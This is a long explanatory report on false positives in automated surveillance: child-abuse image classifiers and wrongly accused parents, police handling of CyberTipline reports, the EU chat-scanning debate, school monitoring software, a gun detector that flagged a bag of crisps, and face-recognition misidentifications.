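Matching can't find a picture that nobody has catalogued. In 2018, Google developed a classifier to recognise new abuse images, and it has let other companies, including Facebook, use it. Google trained it on suspected abuse material from users' accounts and on harmless pictures, so that it would learn not to flag pictures of babies in the bath or children running through sprinklers.

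A classifier makes more mistakes than matching software because it has to estimate what an unfamiliar picture shows, while matching software only has to establish that two pictures are the same. The harmless pictures most likely to fool a classifier are photos of undressed children, because they have the most in common with abuse images, and the people who take them are mostly parents. Human review also helps less here than it does with a false match, because the reviewer sees a naked child, just as the classifier indicated.

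Neither method shows how a picture got into someone's account. A teenager may have received it in a group chat without asking for it, and some people share abuse images because they are outraged by them.

### From the company to a local police station

American companies send what they find to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Members of the public made about 170,000 of these and companies made the rest. Just over 300 companies made reports, and five of them accounted for more than three-quarters of the total.

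A typical report passes through four sets of hands.

1. The company's software flags a file. Staff may look at it, and the company then usually closes the account and sends NCMEC the file with the user's details and internet address.
2. NCMEC's systems compare the file with those its analysts have already labelled. This spares the analysts repeats and lets them concentrate on new pictures, which may show a child who is still being abused.
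3. NCMEC works out where the user probably is and makes the report available to the police there. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States and 9% users inside it. The origin of the other 14% was unknown.
4. A national or regional police unit decides whether the content is a crime under its own law, tries to identify the user and hands the case to a local force.

According to Arab48's *تقارير الذكاء الاصطناعي من "ميتا" تربك تحقيقات استغلال الأطفال* (2026), NCMEC sorts the reports but has no power to hold back the useless ones. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it has enough information for police to act on, and "informational" if the company supplied too little or if the picture is viral and many people have reported it. It counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. Together these exceed the number of reports it received by 2 million,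 so each category's share is only approximate.

According to The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*, police and NCMEC in the United States need a search warrant to open a reported file that nobody at the company has looked at, and getting one can take days or weeks. A company that skips human review to save money therefore slows down the investigation of real offenders and removes a check that protects innocent users.

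### The two fathers

On a Friday night in February 2021, Mark, a stay-at-home father in San Francisco, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and photographed it to track the problem. A nurse asked for pictures ahead of a video appointment the next morning. The doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribed antibiotics, which cleared it up.

Mark's Android phone had copied the photos to Google, and Google's classifier flagged them. Google's procedure calls for a human moderator to look at flagged photos and confirm that they meet the federal definition of abuse material. Two days after Mark took the pictures, Google disabled his account, and he lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his number and couldn't get the security codes he needed to sign in to accounts elsewhere. He had once worked on a large technology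 company's tool for taking down videos, and he assumed that the matter would end as soon as a person looked at it. He filed an appeal explaining the infection. Google rejected it a few days later without giving a reason.

Within a week of the photos, the San Francisco police had searched everything Google held on Mark, including his messages, location history and internet searches. The investigator, Nicholas Hillard, concluded that "no crime occurred". He tried to contact Mark, but the phone number and email address no longer worked, presumably because Google had shut them off. Mark learned of the investigation in December from a letter. He sent Google the police report with a second appeal, which also failed.

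In Houston, a father whom Hill calls Cassio had the same experience a day later. He had photographed his son at a paediatrician's request and sent the pictures to his wife through Google's chat service. Google closed his account while he was buying a house, and the sudden change of email address made his mortgage broker suspicious. A detective called him in that autumn. Cassio showed him the messages from the paediatrician, and the police quickly cleared him.

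The classifier correctly identified what the pictures showed. Hill, who saw Mark's, thought the decision to flag them was understandable because they were explicit photos of a child's genitals. They were harmless because of why he took them, but the proof was in correspondence with a doctor, and Google's reviewers judged the photos without it. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said that paediatricians had briefed the reviewers on medical conditions, but that the reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the photos.

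Google also found what it took to be more evidence against Mark. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that calls the classifier "mistaken", staff went through his whole collection of family and friends' photos. They found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark no longer had access to it, but he guessed that he had filmed his wife and son one morning. A search like this is prone to automation bias. Most parents of small children have thousands of photos, and the more of them a suspicious stranger looks through, the more likely they are to find one that looks wrong.

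Google could have asked Mark for the doctor's message before it refused his appeal. An abuser might invent a medical excuse, but a doctor's record is easy to check. Asking wouldn't have tipped him off, because the notice closing his account already linked to a list of possible reasons that included child sexual abuse. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about these crimes, suspected that Google found it easier to bar people from their accounts than to decide which pictures of children are acceptable.

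NCMEC said it had alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021. That count included Mark's and Cassio's sons, although the reports about them were false.

Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* followed up on the case and reported that neither father got his account back, though one recovered some of his data from the police, who still had the copy Google had given them. Google restored a Colorado mother's account after four months, once the New York Times had raised her case with the company.

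The number of other parents wrongly accused in this way is unknown. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over abuse material in 2021. An error rate of one in a thousand would mean about 270 people were wrongly accused that year, and one in a hundred would mean about 2,700. Jon Callas of the Electronic Frontier Foundation thought that most people would keep quiet about such an accusation, so press reports are a poor guide to the number.

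### Why 126,597 reports are not 126,597 people

OpenAI made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, so its total rose by 69% in a year. The number of suspects may have risen by much less, or by more, because OpenAI also counts follow-up reports with more information on very serious cases, and it reports the same file again when it turns up in another account.

In 2021 Google made over 600,000 reports and closed over 270,000 accounts, or more than two reports for each closed account. If OpenAI's ratio were similar, its 126,597 reports would concern about 57,000 accounts. The number of people would be lower still if some of them opened new accounts after a ban.

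Other reports concern no identifiable person. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, and more than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI models. Amazon's reports contained nothing that police could use to find an offender or a victim. About 182,000 of the remainder involved people who had, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images, so the 1.5 million total is at least eight times the number of offenders reported.

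Old pictures also inflate the totals. Images of one abused child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years. Only 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique.

### How many reports the police can use

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) receives NCMEC's reports about users in Germany, and its staff check each one against German law.

| Year | Reports from NCMEC | Describing a possible crime | Share |
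|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, as of June | more than 500 a day | just over half | just over 50% |
| 2025 | total not given | over 100,000 | – |
| 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 | 52% |
| 2023 | 180,287 | 89,336 | 50% |

Reports nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, from 55,635 to 205,728, but the share that was criminally relevant barely changed between 2023 and 2026. The 2026 figures come from Meister (2026), *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, and the 2025 figure comes from *Keine Entwarnung*, by the police office (BKA). Both 2024 numbers come from a 2025 publication by the interior ministry (BMI), the BKA and the federal commissioner against child abuse (UBSKM). The 2023 row combines a BKA chart of yearly totals with a government answer to the Bundestag (2025).

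The rejected half could include at least three kinds of report, though Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, described it as false reports. A false match or a classifier error accuses someone over a picture that has nothing to do with abuse. A report can also concern a real picture of a child that is lawful, like Mark's, or that breaks American rules but not German ones. Other reports arrive without the image or text that prompted them, so nobody can tell what the user did. The first two kinds are mistakes about a person, but the third may well concern a real offender. The published German figures don't separate the three, so the share of innocent people could be well below 48%.

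The accepted half may also include false accusations, because the BKA judges the picture, and someone other than the account holder may have uploaded it.

Holger Münch, the BKA's president, said that the 2024 reports led his office to pass cases to the state authorities about 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. That is about 8% of the number of reports received, but many reports can end up in one case, so the other 92% were not necessarily worthless. Münch also said that 75% of leads currently end with an identified suspect. If that applies to the 106,353 relevant reports, about 80,000 of them led to an identified suspect, which is roughly five reports for each case passed on.

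An accurate report can still cause unintended harm. Minors make up about half of the suspects in German cases involving sexual images, both of children and of teenagers. The BKA says that many are young people who film themselves or forward pictures without thinking. A classifier that flags a 14-year-old's sexual picture of herself is working as Google or Meta intended, but the police may then investigate the child whom the law on such images is meant to protect.

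### What weak reports cost real victims

In February 2026, American investigators described the burden of such reports during New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, which the state accuses of putting profit before children's safety. Benjamin Zwiebel, a special agent in the state's task force on internet crimes against children, testified that Meta sends many reports and that they are often useless. Another officer, speaking anonymously, said that the number of reports reaching his department had doubled between 2024 and 2025. The department received thousands a month, many without the picture, video or messages that an investigator would need. Some described conduct that wasn't a crime, and others suggested a crime but gave no way to find the suspect.

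Meta denies the state's accusations. According to Arab48, Meta says the US Justice Department has praised its quick cooperation, which has led to arrests. Meta made 13.8 million of the 20.5 million reports that NCMEC received in 2024. It uses AI systems to find suspicious content, and human reviewers check only part of the material before Meta sends its reports.

Some officers blamed the law as much as the software. The REPORT Act of 2024 widened the duty to report to include the enticement of children and sex trafficking, and raised the penalties for failing to report. Companies now risk a fine if they report too little but lose almost nothing by sending weak reports, so they would send more of them even if their classifiers had not changed.

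The police time spent on weak reports depends mostly on how long each one takes to recognise. The BKA set aside about 99,000 reports in 2024. At ten minutes each, they would have taken about 16,500 hours, or the work of ten full-time staff. At three hours each, because an officer had to trace an address or ask a judge for a warrant, they would have taken nearly 300,000 hours, or the work of about 185 staff. Police can dismiss a holiday snap in seconds, so a report of a family photo may take them very little time even when it harms an innocent parent. Reports with too little detail to show whom they concern take the most time.

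Police would otherwise spend those hours searching for children who are in danger now. In 2025, NCMEC marked more than 53,000 reports, about 1 in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. This sorting helps police find urgent cases, but only when a company has supplied enough information to sort by. A report about an abuser that lacks a picture or a location can look the same as thousands of empty reports.

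Better reports would reduce the work for police without any change in how much companies scan. More than 10% of companies' 2025 reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC named 12 companies that left it out of more than half of their reports, including Amazon's AI services, X.AI and Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service. In early 2026, NCMEC noted marked improvements at Amazon, X.AI and the dating app Grindr.

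### The European dispute over private messages

The European Union is debating whether companies should scan private messages at all. EU privacy law forbids companies to monitor messages without users' consent. From 2021, a temporary exemption let them scan voluntarily for abuse material, but the European Parliament refused to extend it and it lapsed on 3 April 2026.

The BKA had warned that reports would fall drastically when the exemption lapsed. By June they had fallen only a little, and the office told Meister that it could not yet establish a connection with the lapse. Opponents of scanning took the small drop as proof that the law was unnecessary. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would go on scanning on other legal grounds, so the figures are weak evidence of what would happen if scanning stopped.

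EU governments restored the exemption in July, and it now runs until 3 April 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*. At second reading, more members of Parliament voted to reject the measure than to keep it, but they fell short of the absolute majority of 360 needed to reject it. Parliament secured an exception for end-to-end encrypted services, whose messages only the sender and recipient can read. The exception also rules out software that checks messages on the user's phone before they are encrypted.

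News outlets disagree about how much human review the restored rules require. bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that companies may pass on a suspected case only after a person has verified it. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* calls that too broad. In its more detailed account, the rules explicitly require human review only for new images and possible grooming (an adult's attempt to win a child's trust for sexual purposes), while companies need only supervise the system in general when it matches known pictures. That division would make sense, since classifiers make mistakes much more often than matching does.

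Critics object that scanning searches everyone, whether or not they are suspected of a crime. In April 2026, Germany's data protection authorities again asked EU lawmakers to rule it out permanently. Critics also say that scanning protects children poorly, and the likely number of false positives partly supports this. Suppose people in the EU send a billion harmless photos a day and a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 10,000. Reviewers would have to open 100,000 private photos a day, many of them of the senders' own children. If the reviewers wrongly passed on 1% of these, the police would get 1,000 false reports a day.

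That is a worst case, and the German figures don't match it. The BKA receives about 500 reports a day in total and rejects about half. Companies presumably set stricter thresholds than the example assumes, or use classifiers on less of their traffic. But the police see only the reports that pass company review, so the German figures don't measure how many harmless family photos company staff opened and dismissed.

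Supporters of scanning answer that matching produces few errors and that classifiers find child victims nobody knows about. Fallon McNulty, who managed the CyberTipline when Google reported the two fathers, said the system was "working as it should" when Google spotted new images, because such an image may show a child who is still in danger. Münch argues that police have fewer chances to stop offenders when they receive fewer reports. According to taz's *Sexuelle Gewalt gegen Kinder*, he told reporters that the BKA receives about 2,000 reports a year from European providers and more than 100,000 criminally relevant ones from NCMEC. He blames European law for the difference and sees the United States as the model. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the law, since most Germans use American platforms.

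A permanent law has been under negotiation since the European Commission proposed one in May 2022. The draft would have let a court or independent authority order services, including encrypted ones, to scan. In October 2025, Denmark, then chairing the member states' talks, proposed dropping compulsory scanning because of persistent concerns about fundamental rights, security and the reliability of the technology, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. By June 2026, the dispute was over whether to let services choose to scan all users, as the member states want, or to make scanning compulsory but only for suspects, according to Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026).

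Parliament's version would avoid most false reports, because suspects are far more likely than other users to be guilty. Software limited to suspects would never have scanned Mark's or Cassio's photos. It would also miss abusers whom nobody suspects, and Google built its classifier to find their victims. Voluntary scanning of everyone can find those children, but it also leads to more cases like the fathers'. A company would do much less harm in such cases if it promptly restored the accounts of people whom the police had cleared.

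The two sides still could not agree on private messages at their sixth round of political talks at the end of September (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). By 26 November the talks had stalled. Parliament insisted that companies scan only particular users and only with a judge's permission, but the Commission and the member states disagreed. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that there was apparently talk of bypassing Parliament's negotiating team.

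## School software and cameras that flag students

Many American schools scan every pupil's writing on school accounts. Some also use software that looks for guns in security camera footage. In the Kansas and Maryland districts described below, most flags did not turn up a real problem. The harm from a mistaken flag depended mainly on whether it went to a school counsellor or to the police.

### From a pupil's account to the school office

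Gaggle's customers included around 1,500 school districts in 2025, according to an Associated Press summary in the New West Record. Its software can read the emails, documents, web links and calendar entries in a student's Google or Microsoft account. A program flags material that may point to self-harm or violence, and what Gaggle calls "trained safety professionals" then remove false positives before anything goes to the school. Students who are suing the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, allege that Gaggle outsources this review to contractors, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. School staff decide how to respond, and may talk to the student, call the parents or call the police.

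The people who review these flags don't know the pupil or what the teacher set for homework. Monitoring software has flagged students for opening web pages with the text of Genesis or *Romeo and Juliet*, according to public records that the Knight First Amendment Institute cites. An English teacher would know why a 14-year-old was reading a play in which two teenagers kill themselves.

The software can also flag words that the writer never sent. At a Florida school that was trying out Lightspeed Alert, a rival product, two students typed something threatening about a teacher and deleted it. Another student told the Associated Press that "they were taken away like five minutes later". *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the Marana school district over a student's punishment for an email draft written off campus. A deleted threat is weaker evidence of a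 plan than a sent one, because the writer may have reconsidered.

Even a correct flag can expose a pupil's private information. Gaggle saves a screenshot of whatever triggered the flag. When reporters asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records, officials accidentally gave them links to screenshots that were not password-protected, including pupils' accounts of their own suicide attempts.

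### What the Kansas records imply

Vendors do not disclose their rates of false alerts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes records from the Lawrence school district, whose figures are public only because the Associated Press requested them. In ten months, Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 reports of possible problems. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 triggered by homework.

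If 65% of 1,200 reports were non-issues, 780 were mistaken, a precision of 35%. Gaggle's reviewers had already removed what they took to be false positives, so the software's own precision was presumably lower. Removing 200 homework reports would have raised precision only to 42%, leaving 580 mistaken reports.

The other 420 reports weren't necessarily emergencies. School officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" means 48, all within those ten months, then 4% of the reports concerned an imminent threat and another 31% concerned something milder that officials still thought worth their attention. A school that wants to know which pupils might need a conversation could be content with 35%, but a police officer on the way to a pupil's house would want to know about the 4%.

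The records leave out the flags that Gaggle's staff dismissed and any pupils in trouble whom the software missed. They also depend on how officials judged each report. If a girl tells the counsellor that her message about dying was a song lyric, the report is probably classed as a non-issue, whether or not she was telling the truth. The district later changed the software's settings to reduce false alerts, so its precision may have improved.

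Calculating a false-positive rate also requires knowing how many pupils were flagged, and that number is available for Vancouver. Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students there in a year, about 10% of the district, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a copy of an investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times. If only 35% of those students had a problem worth attention, as the Lawrence figure suggests, about 1,430 did not. The false-positive rate would then be nearly 7% a year, or about 1 untroubled pupil in 15. At the district's arts school the software flagged about a quarter of all students, perhaps because young artists write more about dark subjects. One of them, Bryn, had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

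Chele Pierce, a counsellor in the district, defended even the false alarms because they let her meet students she didn't know. Under the threshold rule, she has a point. If a mistaken report leads to ten awkward minutes for a pupil, a school can reasonably accept two mistakes for every useful report. But a school used to such minor mistakes may apply the same standard when deciding whether to call the police.

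### Psychiatric examinations and an arrest

In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. The alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation for people who are a danger to themselves or others.

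Some of those 72 examinations may have saved a life. The figures, which officers gave at public school board meetings, show how often police took a child in, but Lurye does not report how many of the children turned out to be in danger. A psychiatric evaluation is a better test than a keyword flagged on a laptop, but the child experiences it as a detention. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said a very high number of children remember involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

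In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote as a joke, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit against the school system, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and ordered a psychological evaluation.

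Her mother, Lesley Mathis, called the remark wrong and stupid but said the context showed it was not a threat. She blamed software that picks up words without looking at context. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school system had not used the product as intended and wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment".

State law is probably part of the explanation too. Tennessee had passed a zero-tolerance law that year requiring schools to immediately report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police. A head teacher who reads the messages and thinks the girl is joking may still feel obliged to call the police. The law leaves less room for the human judgement that Gaggle relies on to catch its software's mistakes. Gaggle could have foreseen this, since it sells to schools that have to obey such laws.

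### The bag of crisps

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, then 16 (17 according to Techdirt), was waiting with three friends for a lift home from football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had a bag of Doritos that his coach had given him. The times below come mainly from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The details about the confidence rating, the screenshot and the dispatch come from the students' lawsuit, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, and no court has tested them.

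- Shortly before 7:04 p.m., Omnilert, a system that searches the school's camera footage for guns, marks an object in Allen's hand as a possible firearm with 90% confidence. The vendor's monitoring staff look at the image and approve the alert.
- 7:04 p.m.: The alert goes out to school and police personnel.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police sergeant review the image, see that there is no gun and cancel the alert. The system sends a cancellation notice to everyone who received the alert.
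- 7:17 p.m.: The principal sends a screenshot of Allen to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It is after hours, so he calls the local police station.
- 7:21 p.m.: Police dispatch officers.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

At least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees and handcuffed them. The lawsuit says they searched all four, while CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* says they searched one. The officers found the crisps. According to the lawsuit, one officer told the boys that "AI is not the best", and another thanked them for not running away. Allen went into therapy and, a month later, was still avoiding the benches where he had been sitting, his grandfather told The Banner, a local news outlet.

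### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

The district's own reviewers did their job in two minutes. The mistakes came before and after them.

The software made the first mistake. Omnilert said the lighting made the bag look like a gun. Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the software had reacted to the angle and position of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly past his fingers. Police showed Allen the picture, and he told The Banner that it looked like a bag of chips. The vendor's reviewer made the second mistake by approving the alert.

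Under the district's procedure, only the central safety office may pass an alert to the police. Principals receive the same alerts "for awareness purposes", but nothing prevented a principal from contacting an officer about a worrying image. The principal told the inspector general's staff that she had opened the link in the text message, paused the video, enlarged the image and tried to reach the safety staff. She noticed the second text, which cancelled the alert, only after police had cleared the grounds. The inspector general accepted that someone zooming in on a phone could miss it.

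That explanation is most plausible if she opened the alert straight away. According to the lawsuit, she opened it more than ten minutes after the cancellation, when the second message should already have been on her phone. Either way, the design made the mistake easy by sending the warning and its cancellation as separate texts. If the page with the video had displayed "cancelled" across the picture, she could hardly have missed it.

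The doubt in her message also seems not to have reached the officers who responded. She wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica. Six minutes after she contacted the resource officer, police arrived looking for a person with a weapon. Ten of the 15 people who received the original alert were from the police department, so some of the officers' colleagues had been told that it was a false alarm. A dispatcher could have found this out with one call to the safety office. The students' lawyers also say that the officers had the photograph and could have looked at it before drawing their guns.

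The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Investigators couldn't confirm that principals had received the original training, because the district supplied no attendance logs. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators that November.

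Allen and his friends are Black, and his family suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at moving objects and doesn't consider race. That doesn't rule out bias, because software that ignores race can still make more mistakes with some people than others, for example if it misreads dark objects against dark skin in poor light. The district has thousands of false alerts and could check for this by comparing them across students and schools. The finding also doesn't cover how people responded to the alert. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about white boys.

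### Thousands of alerts, few guns

Baltimore County's cameras have sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required anyone to tell the police, according to the inspector general. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* and other outlets reported this as a 99% false-positive rate. The actual rate may be a little lower, because an alert about a resource officer's own pistol correctly identifies a gun but doesn't require a call to the police. Most of the alerts were probably still mistakes, even though the software gave at least one of them a 90% confidence rating.

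In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, put the number of false positives in the county at 12 a day. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so each camera would raise a false alert about once every two years. That rate would seem excellent to a shopkeeper with one camera, but the district would get about 4,400 false alerts a year. If people mishandled 1 cancelled alert in 4,000, armed police would arrive at a school by mistake about once a year.

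Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". That is a fair reason to accept low precision, as long as an unconfirmed alert can't bring armed officers to a school. The system also missed a hidden gun in January 2025, before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. A camera can't see a pistol inside a bag, so lowering the threshold would produce more false alerts about objects such as crisp packets without finding guns like that one.

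### The evidence that monitoring saves lives

Educators say monitoring has saved lives, and some are probably right. Lightspeed's chief of staff, Amy Bennett, says the software helps understaffed schools notice early signs of bullying, self-harm and abuse. In Lawrence, where officials cite dozens of imminent threats, school board member Anne Costello defended the software in 2024 as a trade-off "for the greater good". Baltimore County's schools and police gave county councillor Julian Jones examples of alerts that "helped prevent bad outcomes", though their public statement doesn't describe any.

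All this evidence comes from organisations that sell or bought the systems. It also counts threats the software detected rather than deaths it prevented. A friend or parent might have noticed some of the same pupils without the software, and some would never have hurt themselves. The Associated Press and Seattle Times reporters treated the long-term effect on students' safety as an open question.

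A single district can't tell from its own records whether monitoring software prevents suicides. Suppose 1 pupil in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, and monitoring prevents a third of those deaths. A district of 22,000 pupils would go from an average of 2.2 deaths a year to about 1.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers would need about 110 districts of that size, half of them with the software, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Gaggle has enough customers for a study that large. The results would need careful interpretation, because a district may buy the software after a pupil's suicide, and such districts may differ from the rest.

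A district can learn very little about whether Gaggle works from having had no suicides, or only one, since installing it.

### The students' lawsuits and the districts' response

Nine current and former Lawrence students, including journalists and artists, sued their district in August 2025. In their complaint, they allege "drag-net searches" of all students' expression without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Administrators had agreed in 2024 to exempt student journalists from Gaggle to keep their sources confidential, but the plaintiffs say the district never honoured the agreement. According to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026), the district switched from Gaggle to a similar product, ManagedMethods, during the case without announcing it.

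Student journalists asked for the contracts and emails behind the switch and waited months. In June 2026, federal judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that the district had not acted in good faith over the requests and ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026). The ruling concerns the state's open records law, not whether the monitoring was lawful, which a jury is due to consider in January 2027. It could still matter for measuring errors, since the public learned Lawrence's precision through a records request and has no comparable figure for ManagedMethods.

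The four Kenwood students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its school board, the principal and police officers, and the claims range from false arrest to negligence. The students want damages and a court order barring the schools from using Omnilert until training and procedures improve. Omnilert has apologised for what happened to them and says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district still uses the system in all its schools, a spokeswoman said in TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

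Neighbouring districts have been buying similar systems. In February 2026, Montgomery County, Maryland, told families at three high schools that it would test VOLT AI, another program that monitors security cameras. The next day, a 16-year-old shot a classmate at a different school in the county. Loudoun County, Virginia, has signed a five-year contract with VOLT AI, at a cost of $1.1 million in the first year. In *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools*, VOLT AI's founder, Dmitry Sokolowski, told The Banner that he didn't believe an incident like Kenwood's would happen with his product, because a person investigates each flag before it goes to a school or an emergency dispatcher. A person at Kenwood's vendor had also reviewed and approved the image before the alert went out.

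## Face recognition in shops and on streets

Someone looking at the picture can see that a gun detector has mistaken a bag of crisps for a gun. Face-recognition errors are harder to spot because the innocent person often does look like the suspect. In the United States, police have jailed people for months after such errors. In London, police scanned more than three million faces in a year, recorded ten false alerts and arrested nobody because of them. Much of the difference comes from whom the police search for and what they do after a match.

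### Searching a list of faces

Face-recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for another picture, and gives the pair a similarity score. A phone that unlocks for its owner makes one such comparison. Shops and police run *one-to-many* searches, which compare one face with every entry in a collection. In a live search, cameras capture people as they walk past, and the collection is a *watchlist* of people the operator wants to find. The software raises an alert if any score exceeds a threshold the operator sets. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but causes the software to miss more people who are on the watchlist.

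A longer watchlist produces more false matches, as with the fingerprints of abuse images. Suppose a shopper has a 1 in 10 million chance of wrongly matching any one entry. About 1 shopper in 100,000 sets off a false alert with 100 people on the list, and 1 in 200 with 50,000 people. A shop with 1,000 customers a day would have one false alert every 100 days with the shorter list and five a day with the longer one. If most of the added people lived in other cities, the shop would catch few extra thieves.

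Detectives also use face recognition after a crime, which police call *retrospective* face recognition. They take a still from a security camera, for example, and compare it with a database of custody photographs or pictures from the internet. The base rate here is the share of searches in which the offender is in the database. Suppose detectives run 1,000 searches, the offender is in the database in half of them, and the software puts him first in 95% of those. In the other 500 searches, it finds a lookalike above the threshold 40% of the time. The detectives get 475 right names and 200 wrong ones, a precision of 70%. At that precision, a match is a valuable lead but a poor reason to arrest anyone.

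A bigger database is more likely to contain the offender, but it also contains closer lookalikes. Among millions of faces, a stranger may well resemble the suspect closely enough to convince a detective or a witness. A detective who compares the two pictures and agrees with the software therefore adds little evidence, since the software selected this person for that resemblance. Bank records or a timesheet would be separate evidence.

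### Rite Aid's watchlist

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops from October 2012 to July 2020, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. It wanted to spot people it had previously linked to shoplifting or other crimes. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of using the system recklessly.

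Rite Aid had collected tens of thousands of pictures, many of them low-quality, from its security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. According to TheBlaze, staff followed and searched customers and ordered some to leave, and police confronted some of them. The State AG Report adds that employees publicly accused people of past crimes. According to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, Rite Aid had told its staff not to reveal the system to customers or the media. A wrongly accused shopper therefore had little chance of learning what had gone wrong.

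Rite Aid's face recognition system matched some customers with people enrolled because of incidents thousands of miles away. It also flagged the same person at dozens of shops across the country. A long national list of blurry pictures would produce these errors, because a blurry face resembles many people and one bad entry can cause false alerts in every shop that uses the list.

Rite Aid could have found and deleted such entries if it had kept track of its mistakes. According to the FTC (2023), it had no procedure for tracking the rate of false matches or what employees did about them. Later software let employees report a "bad match". The company required them to do so but didn't make sure they did. Without counts of both false and correct matches, nobody can work out the system's precision.

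False matches were more likely in shops where the largest group of local residents was Black or Asian than where it was white. Rite Aid also used the system disproportionately in neighbourhoods where the largest group was not white, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. These two effects multiply, so if a group's neighbourhoods had twice as many cameras and each camera made twice as many mistakes, its members would face four times as many false accusations. The FTC alleged that the system especially harmed Black, Asian, Latino and female customers.

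Rite Aid disputed the allegations. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, it described the system as a pilot in "a limited number of stores" that it had ended more than three years earlier. The company settled, so neither account was tested at trial. The settlement banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. In the police cases that follow, the people arrested had to bring the claims themselves.

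### Months in jail after a false match

On 14 July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint while she was looking after a neighbour's four children in Tennessee. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected her of using stolen identities to take money from banks there. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota. She spent, by her account, 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, where she faced eight felony charges, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

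Her lawyer produced bank records supporting her claim that she was in Tennessee during the thefts, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December. Her lawsuit, which seeks $10 million, says she had lost her home, car and belongings by then. The false match may not account for all her time in custody, because part of her Tennessee detention involved unrelated probation violations, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

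Other people have had similar experiences:

| Person arrested | Police who relied on the match | Time in custody | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
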